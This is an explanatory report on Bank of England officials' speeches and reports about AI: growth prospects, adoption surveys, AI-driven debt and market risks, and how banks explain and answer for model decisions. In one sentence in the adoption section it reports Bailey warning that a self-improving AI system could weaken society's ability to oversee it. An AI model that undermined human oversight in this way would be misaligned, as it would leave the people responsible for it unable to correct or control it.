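# What Bank of England officials have said about AI: productivity, accountability and financial risk

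## The officials, their committees and their main speeches on AI

The Bank of England, the United Kingdom's central bank, sets interest rates, watches over the financial system and supervises banks and insurers. Since 2019 its senior officials have spoken about artificial intelligence in connection with all three jobs. Governor Andrew Bailey has talked mostly about economic growth, which has been weak in Britain since the 2008 financial crisis and which he thinks AI may revive. Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden and several colleagues have talked more about risks, such as credit models that bank managers do not understand and cyber-attacks on payment systems. By autumn 2026 Bailey was also writing about the dangers of frontier AI, the most capable models of the day.

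### Who decides what at the Bank

Three committees take the Bank's main policy decisions, and the Governor chairs each of them. The Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) has nine members, who vote on interest rates to keep inflation at 2%. The Financial Policy Committee (FPC) looks for risks to the whole financial system. It can make banks hold more capital in good times and can give directions or recommendations to other regulators. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises individual banks and insurers, has its own committee for rules and major decisions. A separate regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), oversees markets and how firms treat their customers.

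Officials' speeches do not bind any of these bodies. A speech's value as a guide to future policy depends on the speaker's job and the subject.

In a lecture at Leicester University, Governor Andrew Bailey argued that Britain needs a breakthrough such as AI (BNN Bloomberg, *Britain needs AI to break out of slow growth trap, Bailey says*, 2025). He was giving an economist's opinion, since no committee of the Bank has a tool for raising productivity, meaning output per unit of labour. His opinion bears indirectly on interest rates. The Monetary Policy Committee (MPC), where Bailey is one of nine voters, has to estimate potential supply, which is what the economy can produce when it uses labour and capital at a sustainable rate. If AI raises potential supply, the economy can grow faster without pushing up inflation.

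Breeden's speeches are closer to policy. As Deputy Governor for Financial Stability she sits on all three committees, and the Bank has a legal duty to deal with the risks she describes. In *Engaging with the machine*, Breeden (2024) announced that the Bank would set up a group of outside experts and that the FPC would publish an assessment of AI. She also said that she personally did not think AI yet called for a change in the Bank's approach to supervision, or for new measures to protect the system as a whole. But even she keeps her own view separate from the committee's. In *Agents of change*, given a week before the FPC was due to publish an updated assessment, Breeden (2026) declined to "front-run" it.

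Jonathan Hall, a former trader, and Randall Kroszner, a Chicago economist who once sat on the board of the US Federal Reserve, gave their speeches on AI as external members of the FPC. The Chancellor appoints external members from outside the Bank for their expertise. They vote on the committee but don't run any part of the Bank, so their speeches are best read as contributions to the committee's thinking. They can also speculate more freely than a deputy governor can.

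Executive directors are senior staff, a rank below the deputy governors. When Proudman (2019) gave the speech *Managing machines*, he was in charge of supervising British banks and building societies, so the boards of those firms had good reason to take his remarks as a guide to what his supervisors would ask. Benford (2024), in *TRUSTED AI*, discussed the Bank's use of AI in its own work.

Two texts from 30 September 2026 set out the views of an official and a committee. Ingham (2026), in *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant*, reported that Bailey, in an article on the Bank's website, had called for rigorous testing of frontier models before and after deployment. Bailey thought that a formal regulatory framework might emerge over time but was the wrong place to start. The FPC, in a record of its latest meeting, judged that linked weaknesses in the financial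 system had become more likely to do damage since the summer, citing AI and renewed conflict in the Middle East. Bailey's article is an argument about companies that the Bank does not regulate, while the FPC's record is a collective finding by the body that Parliament made responsible for such risks. *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor* (Harding, 2026) rightly attributes the view on testing to the Governor, though "trumps" goes further than his claim that regulation was the wrong place to start.

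In letters, officials often write for the institution. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that the Bank rejected the committee's description of its approach as "wait and see". The Bank and the PRA also sent ministers a list of planned work that year, which A&O Shearman's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarised; AI was to be a priority for supervisors in 2026. Bailey also heads the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation but cannot make law. Fitzgerald (2026), in *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*, described a letter about frontier AI that Bailey sent in that role in August 2026 to the finance ministers and central bankers of the G20 group of large economies.

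An idea must go through several more steps to become binding. In 2024 Breeden gave the example of critical third parties, the technology companies and other suppliers on which many financial firms depend. The FPC recommended in 2021 that regulators should be able to oversee them, and a legal regime followed in 2023. Even under that regime, regulators can directly oversee a supplier only once the Treasury designates it.

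### The terms the officials use

Machine learning is the oldest technical term in these speeches. It means that a program builds a model from sample data and uses it to predict, recommend or decide, without a programmer writing the rules. Payment companies have long used it to block suspicious transactions. Generative AI produces text, images or other content on request. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many uses; Breeden's example in 2024 was OpenAI's GPT-4. Agentic AI carries out a chain of actions by itself. A customer might one day tell an agent to "refill my fridge", in Breeden's phrase, and leave it to choose and pay for the goods. These categories overlap, since a chatbot is generative AI built on a foundation model, and most of the new agents run on foundation models too.

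The Bank's microprudential supervision aims to keep each bank or insurer safe and sound. For instance, a PRA supervisor might ask whether a bank's managers understand the model that scores its borrowers. The Bank's macroprudential policy protects the financial system as a whole, including from risks created by firms that are each safe on their own. If many funds trade on the same model's output and all sell at once, prices may fall far enough to hurt everybody, even though each fund kept within its own limits.

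### The speeches

| Date | Speaker | Post at the time | Occasion | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June 2019 | James Proudman | Executive Director, UK Deposit Takers Supervision | FCA conference on governance in banking, London | How boards should govern AI |
| October 2020 | Dave Ramsden | Deputy Governor, Markets and Banking | Launch of the AI Public-Private Forum | Safe adoption of AI in finance |
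| May 2024 | Jonathan Hall | External member of the FPC | University of Exeter | Deep learning and financial markets |
| May 2024 | Randall Kroszner | External member of the FPC | City Week, London | Disruptive innovation and regulation |
| 25 September 2024 | James Benford | Executive Director and Chief Data Officer | Central Bank AI Conference | The Bank's own use of AI |
| 31 October 2024 | Sarah Breeden | Deputy Governor, Financial Stability | Conference of the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the Bank for International Settlements, Hong Kong | AI and financial stability |
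| March 2025 | Andrew Bailey | Governor | Lecture at Leicester University | Slow growth and AI as a possible remedy |
| October 2025 | Andrew Bailey | Governor | Event in Scotland | A "pragmatic" approach to AI |
| 21 May 2026 | Andrew Bailey | Governor | Cutlers' Feast, Sheffield | AI, growth, jobs and skills |
| 30 June 2026 | Sarah Breeden | Deputy Governor, Financial Stability | European Central Bank forum, Sintra | AI agents in cyber-attacks, trading and payments |
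| 30 September 2026 | Andrew Bailey | Governor | Article on the Bank's website | Testing and control of frontier AI |
| 9 November 2026 | Andrew Bailey | Governor | Swiss Institute of International Studies lecture, University of Zurich | Central bank independence, with remarks on AI investment |

More senior Bank officials took up AI over time. In 2019 a head of supervision discussed it at a conference on bank governance, and from 2025 the Governor discussed it himself before general audiences. Bailey gave *Can AI make cutlery?* (2026) at a dinner of the Sheffield cutlery trade. Some of the later texts are only partly about AI. The Bank published the Zurich lecture under a title about central bank independence, as EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026) noted, and the press picked out Bailey's remarks on AI. His tone has also varied. In Scotland,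 according to MLex's *BOE's Bailey calls for 'pragmatic' approach to AI* (2025), he told "the alarmists" that everyone had a responsibility to solve the problems of AI "rather than just broadcast them". Less than a year later he warned that a powerful self-improving system could weaken society's ability to oversee it.

### How many firms use AI

Much of what the officials say about AI in finance rests on the four surveys that the Bank and the FCA have run together, in 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2026. In the 2026 survey, 86% of firms had adopted AI, up from 75% in 2024. Jakubowski (2026) reported the 86% figure in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* on 26 October 2026, the day the survey came out.

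The mix of firms answering the survey by the Bank of England and the FCA has changed each time. In 2019 the two authorities wrote to almost 300 firms and 106 replied, according to the FCA. For the second survey they contacted 168 firms and 71 replied. The Bank's *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2022) reports that 51 of the 73 firms the Bank contacted replied, but only 20 of the 95 the FCA contacted did. No small fintech company or start-up took part. The Bank warned that firms already using machine learning might be more likely to respond, and that the findings should not be treated as representative of the whole industry. In 2024 the number of replies rose to 118, including 50 from UK banks, 19 from insurers and 18 from international banks.

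The fourth survey was open during July 2026. In *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, Berchem (2026) told clients of the law firm Burges Salmon that all firms were encouraged to complete it. An open invitation brings in more firms, but those enthusiastic about AI may still be more likely to respond, so the 86% may be somewhat high for the industry as a whole.

The meaning of "use" has also changed. The first two surveys covered machine learning, and the headline figure for 2022, 72%, was the share of firms "using or developing" it. Simple linear regression, a standard statistical method, did not count. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) instead covered artificial intelligence, defined broadly as the simulation of human intelligence by machines, and separated firms already using AI (75%) from those planning to within three years (another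 10%).

In her Hong Kong speech previewing the 2024 results, Breeden said that adoption had risen from 53% in 2022. The full report, published three weeks later, gives 58% for 2022, with a further 14% of firms planning to use AI. Together these make up the 72% in the original headline, so 58% is probably correct. Either way, the rise to 75% is only a rough guide to the trend, because the sample and the question both changed between the surveys.

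A firm counts as a user if it has at least one AI application. In 2024 the median firm had nine, while the median was 39 for large UK banks and 49 for large international banks. Firms rated 62% of their uses as of low importance to the business and 16% as of high importance. Foundation models accounted for 17% of uses. The most common use was making internal processes more efficient, at 41% of firms, followed by cybersecurity at 37% and fraud detection at 33%. Fewer firms used AI where a mistake could threaten a bank or move a market. By Breeden's figures, 16% used it to assess credit risk and 11% used it for algorithmic trading. Adoption ranged from 95% of insurers to 57% of the group that includes exchanges and payment companies.

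A government survey from early 2025 found much lower adoption than the Bank and FCA surveys. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* reports that only 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI, against 16% across the economy. Part of the gap between the surveys must come from differences in their samples. The government's category includes property firms, and across the economy large firms adopted AI at more than twice the rate of small ones, while the Bank and the FCA hear mainly from banks and insurers. Their surveys are a fair guide to the institutions that matter most for financial stability, but a poor guide to the small brokers and advisers who make up much of the industry by number.

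### The forum, the discussion paper and the consortium

Firms that answered the 2019 survey wanted more contact between the authorities and the industry. In response, the Bank and the FCA set up the AI Public-Private Forum in 2020, and Ramsden launched it that October. According to Mondo Visione, the forum was to meet quarterly for a year to discuss data, model risk management and governance. Its task was to find out what was holding back the safe use of AI and what might help.

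In 2022 the Bank and the FCA published a discussion paper, which regulators use to seek views before they propose any rules, on how well existing regulation dealt with AI. UK financial regulation is largely technology-agnostic, so the same rules and expected outcomes apply whatever technology a firm uses. The regulators also asked whether AI needed something extra, such as a named senior manager responsible for it. Breeden was later reassured by the replies because many respondents saw no regulatory barrier to the responsible use of AI. The Bank's survey of the same year was a little less reassuring. Almost half of the firms in it said that PRA or FCA rules constrained their use of machine learning, and a quarter cited a lack of clarity in the rules. Both findings may hold, since rules can constrain the use of AI without preventing it.

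The AI Consortium, which Breeden announced in October 2024, began work in May 2025. The Bank and the FCA run it, and its members come from finance, technology companies and universities. It cannot make rules. Breeden wanted it to show the authorities in more depth what AI can do for finance and how firms are handling the risks, and to help the Bank decide whether further guidelines were needed. By June 2026 she was using it to explore how firms could keep AI agents accountable when no person can approve every action. The Bank and the PRA promised ministers a report on its work during 2026.

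## How much growth AI may bring, and when

### Bailey's case for AI

Bailey's argument starts from how much British growth has slowed since the financial crisis. In his Leicester lecture, *Growth*, Bailey (2025) divided the growth in Bank staff's estimates of potential supply into contributions from labour supply and productivity.

| Period | Growth of potential supply per year | From productivity | From labour supply |
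|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2008 | 2.6% | 2.2 points | 0.4 points |
| 2009–2019 | 1.3% | 0.3 points | 1.0 points |
| 2020–2023 | 0.7% | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |

Between the first two periods, productivity's contribution fell by 1.9 points, and faster growth in the workforce offset only 0.6 points of that. Extra workers also do little for living standards, because more people share the extra output. Bailey put less weight on the years after 2019, which Covid distorted.

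Small differences in growth add up over time. In the Sheffield speech, Bailey used slightly different periods and said that income per head had grown 2.0% a year before the crisis and 0.6% a year since. Over 20 years, income per head rises by about 49% at the first rate and about 13% at the second. An income of £30,000 would grow to about £44,600 in the first case and £33,800 in the second.

Slow growth also makes public debt harder to carry. Bailey (2025), in *Global economic outlook panel*, gave the Group of Thirty, a body of senior central bankers, financiers and economists, what he called a naive calculation. If the British economy had grown 2.5% a year for the previous fifteen years, with the same government borrowing, public debt would be 82% of national income instead of 96%.

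Bailey argued that a large and lasting rise in growth "most probably" needs a big technological advance. If Britain already uses its workers, land and machines about as well as current technology allows, he reasoned, it can get much more out of them only with better technology. In the past the largest advances came from general purpose technologies, which have uses across most of the economy, keep getting better and cheaper, and make further inventions easier. The economic historian Nick Crafts counted three of them: steam, electricity, and information and communication technology. He estimated that the last of these had raised productivity as much by 2006 as steam did in roughly the century to 1910. Bailey took this as a reason for optimism, since it suggests that societies have become better at using such technologies.

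In Sheffield, Bailey listed five such technologies, adding the internal combustion engine and chemistry. He left out cheap steel, Sheffield's own great innovation, because it is a product that many industries use rather than a technology. Economists have no agreed list, so any forecast based on the past record relies on a few cases chosen by judgement.

How much Britain needs a new technology depends on why its productivity growth slowed. In Leicester, Bailey said the cause could be lasting damage from the financial crisis, or that the gains from computers and the internet were already fading before it. He thought the evidence favoured the second explanation, though both could be true. But fading gains from computers cannot easily explain why Britain did worse than other countries. Kroszner (2024), in *Balancing the productivity opportunities of financial technology and AI*, pointed out that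 British output per hour grew 0.5% a year from 2012 to 2022, half the rate in the United States and in the rich countries of the OECD as a whole. British firms could buy the same computers and software as American ones. If they were slow to make good use of them, they may be slow with AI too.

Bailey thinks AI is the most likely candidate for the next general purpose technology. In Leicester he said it appeared to have that potential, and in Sheffield he added that he meant AI combined with robotics. AI clearly meets part of the definition, because it keeps improving and people use it in many industries, although most British businesses had not adopted it by early 2025. It is harder to show that AI is already leading to many inventions in other industries, and Bailey expects most of the growth to come from such inventions.

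His last premise is that the workforce will contribute less to growth than it once did. Britain's population grew about 1.2% a year from 1780 to 1870, which gave the Industrial Revolution a fast-growing supply of labour. Today the population is ageing. For some years women offset this by staying in work longer, partly because their state pension age rose to match men's, but Bailey thinks that source of extra workers is running out. He told the Group of Thirty that tariffs were also hurting growth by shrinking the markets in which firms can specialise, and that Brexit would hold back British growth for the foreseeable future. With less help from workers and trade, Britain has to rely more on technology, which is why Bailey wants AI to succeed.

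### Why the gains may take years

Bailey warned his audience in Sheffield not to expect the growth soon. James Watt's steam engine took eight decades to make a major contribution to growth. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but electricity didn't meaningfully raise productivity for another four decades. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere "but in the productivity statistics".

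Bailey's main explanation is that a new technology needs complementary inventions. A factory owner who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor gained fairly little. The larger gains came when factories put a small motor on each machine and rearranged the floor to suit the work. In the meantime, an invention can even expand the old way of doing things. Bailey gave the example of nineteenth-century Sheffield, where early innovations at first led to more work for traditional craftsmen.

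Productivity may also dip while firms experiment, and statisticians may measure it badly. Kroszner described Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson's theory of this, the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm takes five of its hundred employees off their normal work for a year to reorganise the business around AI. Statisticians count the hours of all hundred but mostly miss the value of the know-how and procedures the five are creating, so measured productivity falls. Years later the firm sells more because of that know-how, and it looks more productive than it is because nobody recorded the know-how as an investment. Plotted over time, the gap between measured and true productivity dips and then rises, like a J.

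Bailey expects AI to move faster than steam did. He said in Sheffield that a new model now lasts three or four months before a better one replaces it. AI might also speed up the complementary work. Bessemer had to plan how to use his discovery, test each step of the plan and then carry it out. Bailey thought AI that learns by trial and error could do much of this with less time, money and human effort. Even so, he expected it to be "somewhat longer" before AI contributed substantially to growth. In his view, automating existing tasks brings smaller gains than wholly new products and activities do.

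These historical delays are only a loose guide, because their length depends on when one starts counting. Kroszner gave steam 60 years, counting from Watt's patent of 1769 until steam matched water as a source of power in Britain. For AI the starting point could be the first research programs of the 1950s, the spread of machine learning in the 2010s or the release of ChatGPT in 2022. A delay as long as electricity's four decades would end in the 2060s if counted from 2022, but would have ended in the 1990s if counted from the 1950s.

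### Forecasts and the evidence so far

Bailey has not put a number on AI's contribution to growth. Kroszner quoted two forecasts from 2023. Goldman Sachs thought that generative AI could add just under 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in Britain and the United States in the ten years after its widespread adoption. McKinsey's global estimate was up to 0.6% a year by 2040. Productivity's contribution to growth fell by 1.9 points after 2008. Goldman's estimate would restore roughly three-quarters of that loss, and McKinsey's about a third. Kroszner endorsed neither forecast. He said that the effect was very uncertain and would depend on speed and scale, and he asked his audience to take seriously the possibility that AI would be far more disruptive than ordinary innovation. Bailey's emphasis is different, but the two views are compatible, because people can take up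 a tool within months while the economy takes years to reorganise around it.

The gains recorded so far are small. *The Central Bank Measured Me And Found Me Underwhelming* (Hermes, 2026) reports that businesses estimated AI had raised productivity by about 0.5% over three years, citing the Bank's Monetary Policy Report for November 2026. A bot appears to have written the post, so the figure needs checking against the Bank's report. If the figure is right, AI has been adding less than 0.2 percentage points a year, under a tenth of what Britain lost.

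Software is a good place to look for larger effects, because programmers took up AI early. The researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). People still have to decide what to build, test it and find users. This fits fairly closely with Bailey's argument about complementary changes. The count of releases may miss some benefits, such as better versions of existing programs, and a 30% rise, though far smaller than 180%, is still large compared with ordinary productivity growth.

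In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the American economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had so far raised US national income by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. These figures measure the effect of spending on AI. He called the signs that AI was making people more productive "debatable and not large".

All of this fits both Bailey's prediction of a delay and the more pessimistic view that AI's gains will always be modest, since both would lead us to expect modest gains in 2026. The J-curve also predicts weak productivity figures in the early years, so those figures can't separate it from the pessimistic view either. Faster productivity growth in industries that have already reorganised around AI would be better evidence. Bailey told the Group of Thirty not to look for it everywhere at once. During the Industrial Revolution,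 cotton textiles grew rapidly while the economy as a whole grew more slowly than historians once believed.

### Jobs and wages

Speaking in Leicester in March 2025, Bailey said he did not believe AI would lead to mass unemployment, just as the Industrial Revolution had not. He said AI would assist some workers and replace others, and employers would redesign many jobs. He also acknowledged the suffering during the Industrial Revolution.

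By December 2025 he sounded more worried. In a BBC radio interview he said that AI was likely to displace people from their jobs, as machines had in the Industrial Revolution. He also raised the problem of entry-level work. Junior staff in professions such as law and accountancy learn by doing routine tasks. If AI does those tasks, firms may save money now but have too few experienced people later.

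This was consistent with what he had said in March, because many people can lose their jobs without mass unemployment if most of them find other work. How many of them do so depends on several effects, which Bailey set out in Sheffield using a framework by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. First, AI displaces people from tasks that it can do better or more cheaply, as when a chatbot answers customers. Second, it creates new tasks for people, such as the work data scientists do. Third, it raises output. If AI helps doctors read scans faster, hospitals can treat more patients and may need more doctors. Fourth, AI may mostly replace labour, so that a larger share of income goes to profits and a smaller share to wages. Employment can then fall even as pay rises for the few people with the skills to manage AI systems.

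The doctors in Bailey's example benefit because many patients are waiting for scans. A company that answers complaints more cheaply will not necessarily receive more of them, so its staff have less reason to expect extra work. The same technology can therefore increase employment in one occupation and reduce it in another. New tasks are also little help to someone who lost a job five years before they appeared.

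In Sheffield, Bailey also noted that productivity rose from the 1780s, during the Industrial Revolution, but real wages stagnated until the 1840s, a period that economic historians call the Engels Pause. Skilled craftsmen's wages fell while factories hired unskilled workers, including children. Electrification went better for workers, with faster growth in real wages, more demand for skilled labour and less inequality. Bailey concluded that new technology has not always affected work in the same way. He thought AI might affect skilled and entry-level jobs more than earlier technologies had, and the only remedy he was sure would help was education and training in AI.

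British data do not yet show whether AI is taking jobs. Shortly before Bailey's BBC interview, the Office for National Statistics reported that unemployment had risen to 5.1% in the three months to October 2025, with young people hit particularly hard. The loss of entry-level jobs to AI could produce this pattern, but so could the government's increase in employers' payroll taxes that April, which discourages firms from hiring young and low-paid staff. A 5.1% rate is also far from mass unemployment.

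### What happens if the gains come late

Share prices already reflect much of the growth that Bailey hopes AI will bring. In his Group of Thirty remarks, he said that AI could be the next big technology and still threaten financial stability along the way, through "stretched valuations". He gave an example from his doctoral research on the Lancashire cotton industry, where many investors lost their money even though cotton was the leading industry of the Industrial Revolution. After war with France resumed in 1803, firms with about 40% of Manchester's cotton-spinning capacity went out of business within a year, and new firms took over only a little more than half of that capacity.

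Bailey returned to the subject in August 2026, when he warned of stretched AI prices alongside heavy government borrowing and problems in private credit (Alencar, 2026, *Andrew Bailey warns markets are not ready for the rise (or fall)*). A month later he said, "Not everybody always wins" (Dina, 2026, *‘Not everybody always wins’*). In a Zurich lecture in November, he said that AI's returns might be lower than investors expected, or might be as good as expected but arrive late, as with electricity. He added that "everyone is priced to be a winner", although competing firms cannot all win (Alencar, 2026, *Bailey warns AI may not ‘live up’ to market expectations*). He recalled Netscape, whose web browser led the market in the 1990s before Microsoft overtook it. A loss of public trust could also bring prices down, EconoTimes reported. Bailey did not say that AI shares were in a bubble, and he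 called spotting bubbles "an imprecise science".

Late returns are more dangerous when companies have borrowed to invest, because lenders expect interest on time even if shareholders can wait for profits. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (December 2025), the FPC said that the use of debt to finance AI was growing quickly, and that by some industry estimates spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years. It also judged that US share prices were close to their most stretched since the dot-com bubble.

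A year later the borrowing was much larger. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reported the Bank's estimate that AI-related bond issues by the hyperscalers, the large technology firms that run the biggest data centres, would more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion. That would be about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings. Dina reported at the start of October that the Bank's broader figure for AI debt issued in 2026 was already about $450 billion. The hyperscalers owed or had promised more than $4 trillion, including off-balance-sheet commitments such as leases and guarantees.

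The FPC called this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November. Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in a company that spends the money on its chips. The chipmaker reports a sale and the company reports an investment, but neither has earned anything from an outside customer, and trouble at one soon spreads to the other. Guarantees and leases held in separate legal entities make it hard for lenders to see who would bear a loss. The Bank said these commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their forecasts of AI revenue.

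In one week that month, companies in the Nasdaq composite, a US share index heavy in technology, lost more than $4 trillion of market value, then recovered part of it. Some hedge funds made the falls worse by selling to reduce their borrowing. The damage to other markets was limited, but the Bank warned that in a more severe shock, investors with losses on shares might also sell government bonds.

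A loss of confidence in AI could reduce British growth sooner than a lack of productivity gains would. By October 2026 Bailey was saying the economy had proved more resilient than expected, amid signs of AI investment, according to Central Banking's *Little evidence of second-round inflation in UK* (2026). In Zurich he said that AI investment was supporting activity, particularly in business services. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey Sees AI Aiding UK Activity* (2026) noted that he gave no estimate of the effect. Firms that buy computers and hire consultants add to demand straight away, whether or not the investment later makes anyone more productive. If investors lost confidence, that spending could fall before any productivity gains arrived.

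While the boom lasts, the same delay makes interest rates harder to set, because the extra spending comes before any rise in potential supply. The FPC thought AI investment might already be pushing up real interest rates around the world by increasing demand for capital, which would make borrowing more expensive for governments, households and other businesses. Jonathan Haskel, a former member of the Monetary Policy Committee, doubts that even a real productivity boom would justify lower rates. He told Robinson, in *AI Boom Doesn't Justify Lower Rates*, that consumers in central banks' models look ahead, so people who expect AI to make them richer start spending more before it does.

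## Explaining AI decisions and answering for them

A bank that wants large productivity gains from AI has to let it do work that staff used to do, including making some decisions. This raises problems of explainability and accountability. Explainability is how far people can say why a model gave a particular output, and accountability is about who answers for the decision and its results. These problems are separate, because a bank may have a simple, clear scoring formula that nobody is responsible for, or a named executive who is responsible for a model that nobody can explain.

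### Breeden's sub-prime example

In Hong Kong in 2024, Breeden imagined an AI model that rates sub-prime mortgages as low-risk. Sub-prime mortgages are home loans to people with poor credit records, and losses on them in the United States helped set off the 2008 financial crisis. The model might be wrong, or it might have found a pattern in the data that traditional analysis missed. Breeden asked how a bank could tell which was true if nobody could explain the model's output.

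An explanation would help the bank's analysts a good deal. If the low risk scores depend mainly on rising house prices, the model will probably fail when prices drop. Borrowers in trouble can sell or refinance while prices rise, so data from those years contain few defaults. If the scores depend instead on years of rent paid on time, that might be real evidence about borrowers whom lenders have wrongly turned away. But the analysts would still know only what the model relied on. They would have to find out whether the pattern holds in a recession, and mortgage defaults can take years to appear.

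Making an executive responsible for the loans gives that executive a strong reason to limit the lending until somebody has checked whether the loans are safe, though it doesn't settle that question.

One objection is that human judgement is opaque too. A loan officer may be unable to say why an applicant seemed unreliable, or may give a reason that had little to do with the decision. Breeden accepted that human decisions can be hard to explain, but replied that "a person can be held to account". This is true, but it is a point about accountability rather than explainability, and a bank can also make a person answer for what a model does. The harder problem is fairness, because it makes little sense to punish an executive for an error that nobody could have seen. An executive who cannot explain a model therefore needs other evidence that relying on it was sensible, such as test results or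 a cap on the lending it can approve.

### The early speeches

Proudman began his 2019 speech with an example of AI decisions that people were able to explain. A large technology company, which he did not name, built a tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars. The company trained it on ten years of CVs, most of them from men, and the tool learned to prefer men. It marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Within a year the company realised that the scores for technical jobs were not gender-neutral.

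The results gave the flaw away. Proudman concluded that firms should test a model while they are using it as well as before they approve it, and that in some cases a person should be able to override it. He gave boards three principles:

- Make the governance of data a priority, including which data to use, how to model and test them, and whether the results are correct.
- Keep overseeing the incentives and responsibilities of the people who work with AI.
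- Make sure that the board and senior managers have the skills and controls to handle the transition, because changing many systems and jobs at once is risky.

Proudman supported the second principle with an argument about ethics. If a manager tells an employee to do something wrong, the employee can refuse or report it, so a bad instruction has to get past two people. A machine doesn't provide that check. Proudman thought this would shift responsibility up to the board and perhaps down to junior technical staff, with less reliance on the judgement of middle managers. The argument is slightly weaker now that developers train language models to refuse some harmful requests, but those refusals are unreliable, and a bank cannot discipline a model that fails to refuse.

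He also expected blame to become harder to assign. If a bank buys a model off the shelf and it goes wrong, the supplier may have designed it badly or the bank may have used it badly, and finding out which may take a long time.

Sixteen months later Ramsden (2020), in *Opening remarks at the launch of the Artificial Intelligence Public Private Forum*, arranged the risks in four levels: data, models, firms and the financial system. Breeden's mortgage example shows how a problem at one level can lead to problems at the next. The data might cover only years of rising house prices, and a model trained on them would then work badly in a downturn. The firm might have nobody responsible for noticing, and if many lenders made the same mistake, the losses could spread through the system. Explainability belongs mostly to the model level and accountability to the firm level. Ramsden described existing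 regulation as somewhat fragmented, with different rules for data, model risk and governance, and said policy had to balance high-level principles against more detailed rules.

### What makes AI different

By 2024 Breeden was asking whether AI differed enough from older models to need different treatment. She described the tendency of many firms to rely on the same few models, and four features that matter inside a single firm.

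AI models can update themselves as they learn from new data, so their behaviour may drift from what the firm intended. But a bank can freeze a credit model between approved updates, and a language model usually stays fixed until its developer releases a new version. If a firm rents a language model, an update the firm did not choose may still change how the model behaves.

They can also be hard to explain, as in the mortgage example. The third feature is the breadth of their training data. Foundation models learn from so many large datasets that it is very difficult to check whether poor or biased data have distorted them. With the recruitment tool, the company could at least check its own CVs.

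Finally, AI models can be autonomous. Breeden worried that a model could make decisions without any senior manager who understood the reasons for them and was directly accountable. In that year's survey by the Bank and the FCA, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making. Breeden said roughly half of these involved a person at some point and the rest were completely automatic, which would make about 27% of all uses completely automatic. But according to The Asian Banker's *UK's FCA sharpens AI oversight as banks deploy models at scale*, a joint report by the Bank and the FCA put autonomous decision-making at only around 2% of uses. That gap is too wide to be due to rounding. The 2% is probably more reliable, because Breeden spoke before the full results came out and her figure for adoption in 2022 also differed from the published one.

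Only a third of the firms in the 2024 survey said they completely understood the AI they used. Breeden was not surprised that the figure was below 100%, since firms partly learn a new technology by using it. But she expected boards to oversee AI more rigorously as it spread to lending, capital management and trading. Outside suppliers may explain some of the gap, because a third of the AI uses in the same survey came from third parties. Firms also assessed their own understanding, so some that claimed to understand their AI completely may have been overconfident, while some that reported less understanding may have examined their AI more closely.

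AI agents have spread since then. Phoebe Seers of Reuters cited a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in which 52% of finance firms were using agentic AI by mid-2026. Comparing this with the 2% figure doesn't show how much autonomous decision-making has grown, because the 2% is a share of uses rather than firms. In the survey figure, a firm with one agent that helps with research counts as much as a firm that lets agents approve payments.

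### The senior managers' regime

British law already makes named people answer for what happens in a bank or insurer. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began with banks in 2016, after the financial crisis had shown how hard it was to hold individual executives responsible for a bank's failures. Each senior manager has a written statement of the areas he or she is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can take action against the manager, but it has to show that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position to prevent the breach.

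These are the "reasonable steps" that officials repeatedly mention. PA Consulting's *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far* explains that the regime has never required senior managers to do everything themselves. They can delegate work, outsource it and use complex technology, but they must oversee it effectively and have evidence that they understand and manage the risks.

For the executive in charge of mortgages in Breeden's example, reasonable steps might include testing the model on data from a past housing crash, capping the loans it can approve and making sure that somebody has the authority to switch it off. An executive who did all this and still lost money might have met the standard, because it concerns the manager's conduct. An executive who relied only on the supplier's marketing material when approving the model probably would not have met it.

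But nobody has settled what counts as "reasonable steps" for AI. In 2019 Proudman asked what the phrase could mean when machines "learn and change over time". In 2024 Breeden said that most respondents to the regulators' 2022 discussion paper wanted practical guidance on it. She noted that the existing guidance was written when autonomous decision-making technology was not widespread.

*FS2/23*, the Bank of England's summary of the replies, reports that most respondents were wary of making one senior manager responsible for AI. Respondents said firms' existing governance and the senior managers' regime were enough to deal with AI risks.

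There is a practical case for their view. A large bank may use AI in lending, fraud detection and customer service. If a single executive answered for all of it, the head of lending could blame bad loans on the head of AI, who may know little about lending. But if responsibility is split, each accountable person or body may be able to blame another when a model fails. According to Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024), 84% of firms in the 2024 survey had a person accountable for their overall AI framework, and 72% said that their executive leadership was accountable for individual uses. Yet most firms named three or more accountable people or bodies. The firms that opposed a specific duty also employ the executives who would have to carry it, so their opposition is weak evidence that the duty is unnecessary. Breeden did not rule out such a duty, and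 said the Bank should keep examining ways to improve the governance of AI.

### Rules that ignore the technology

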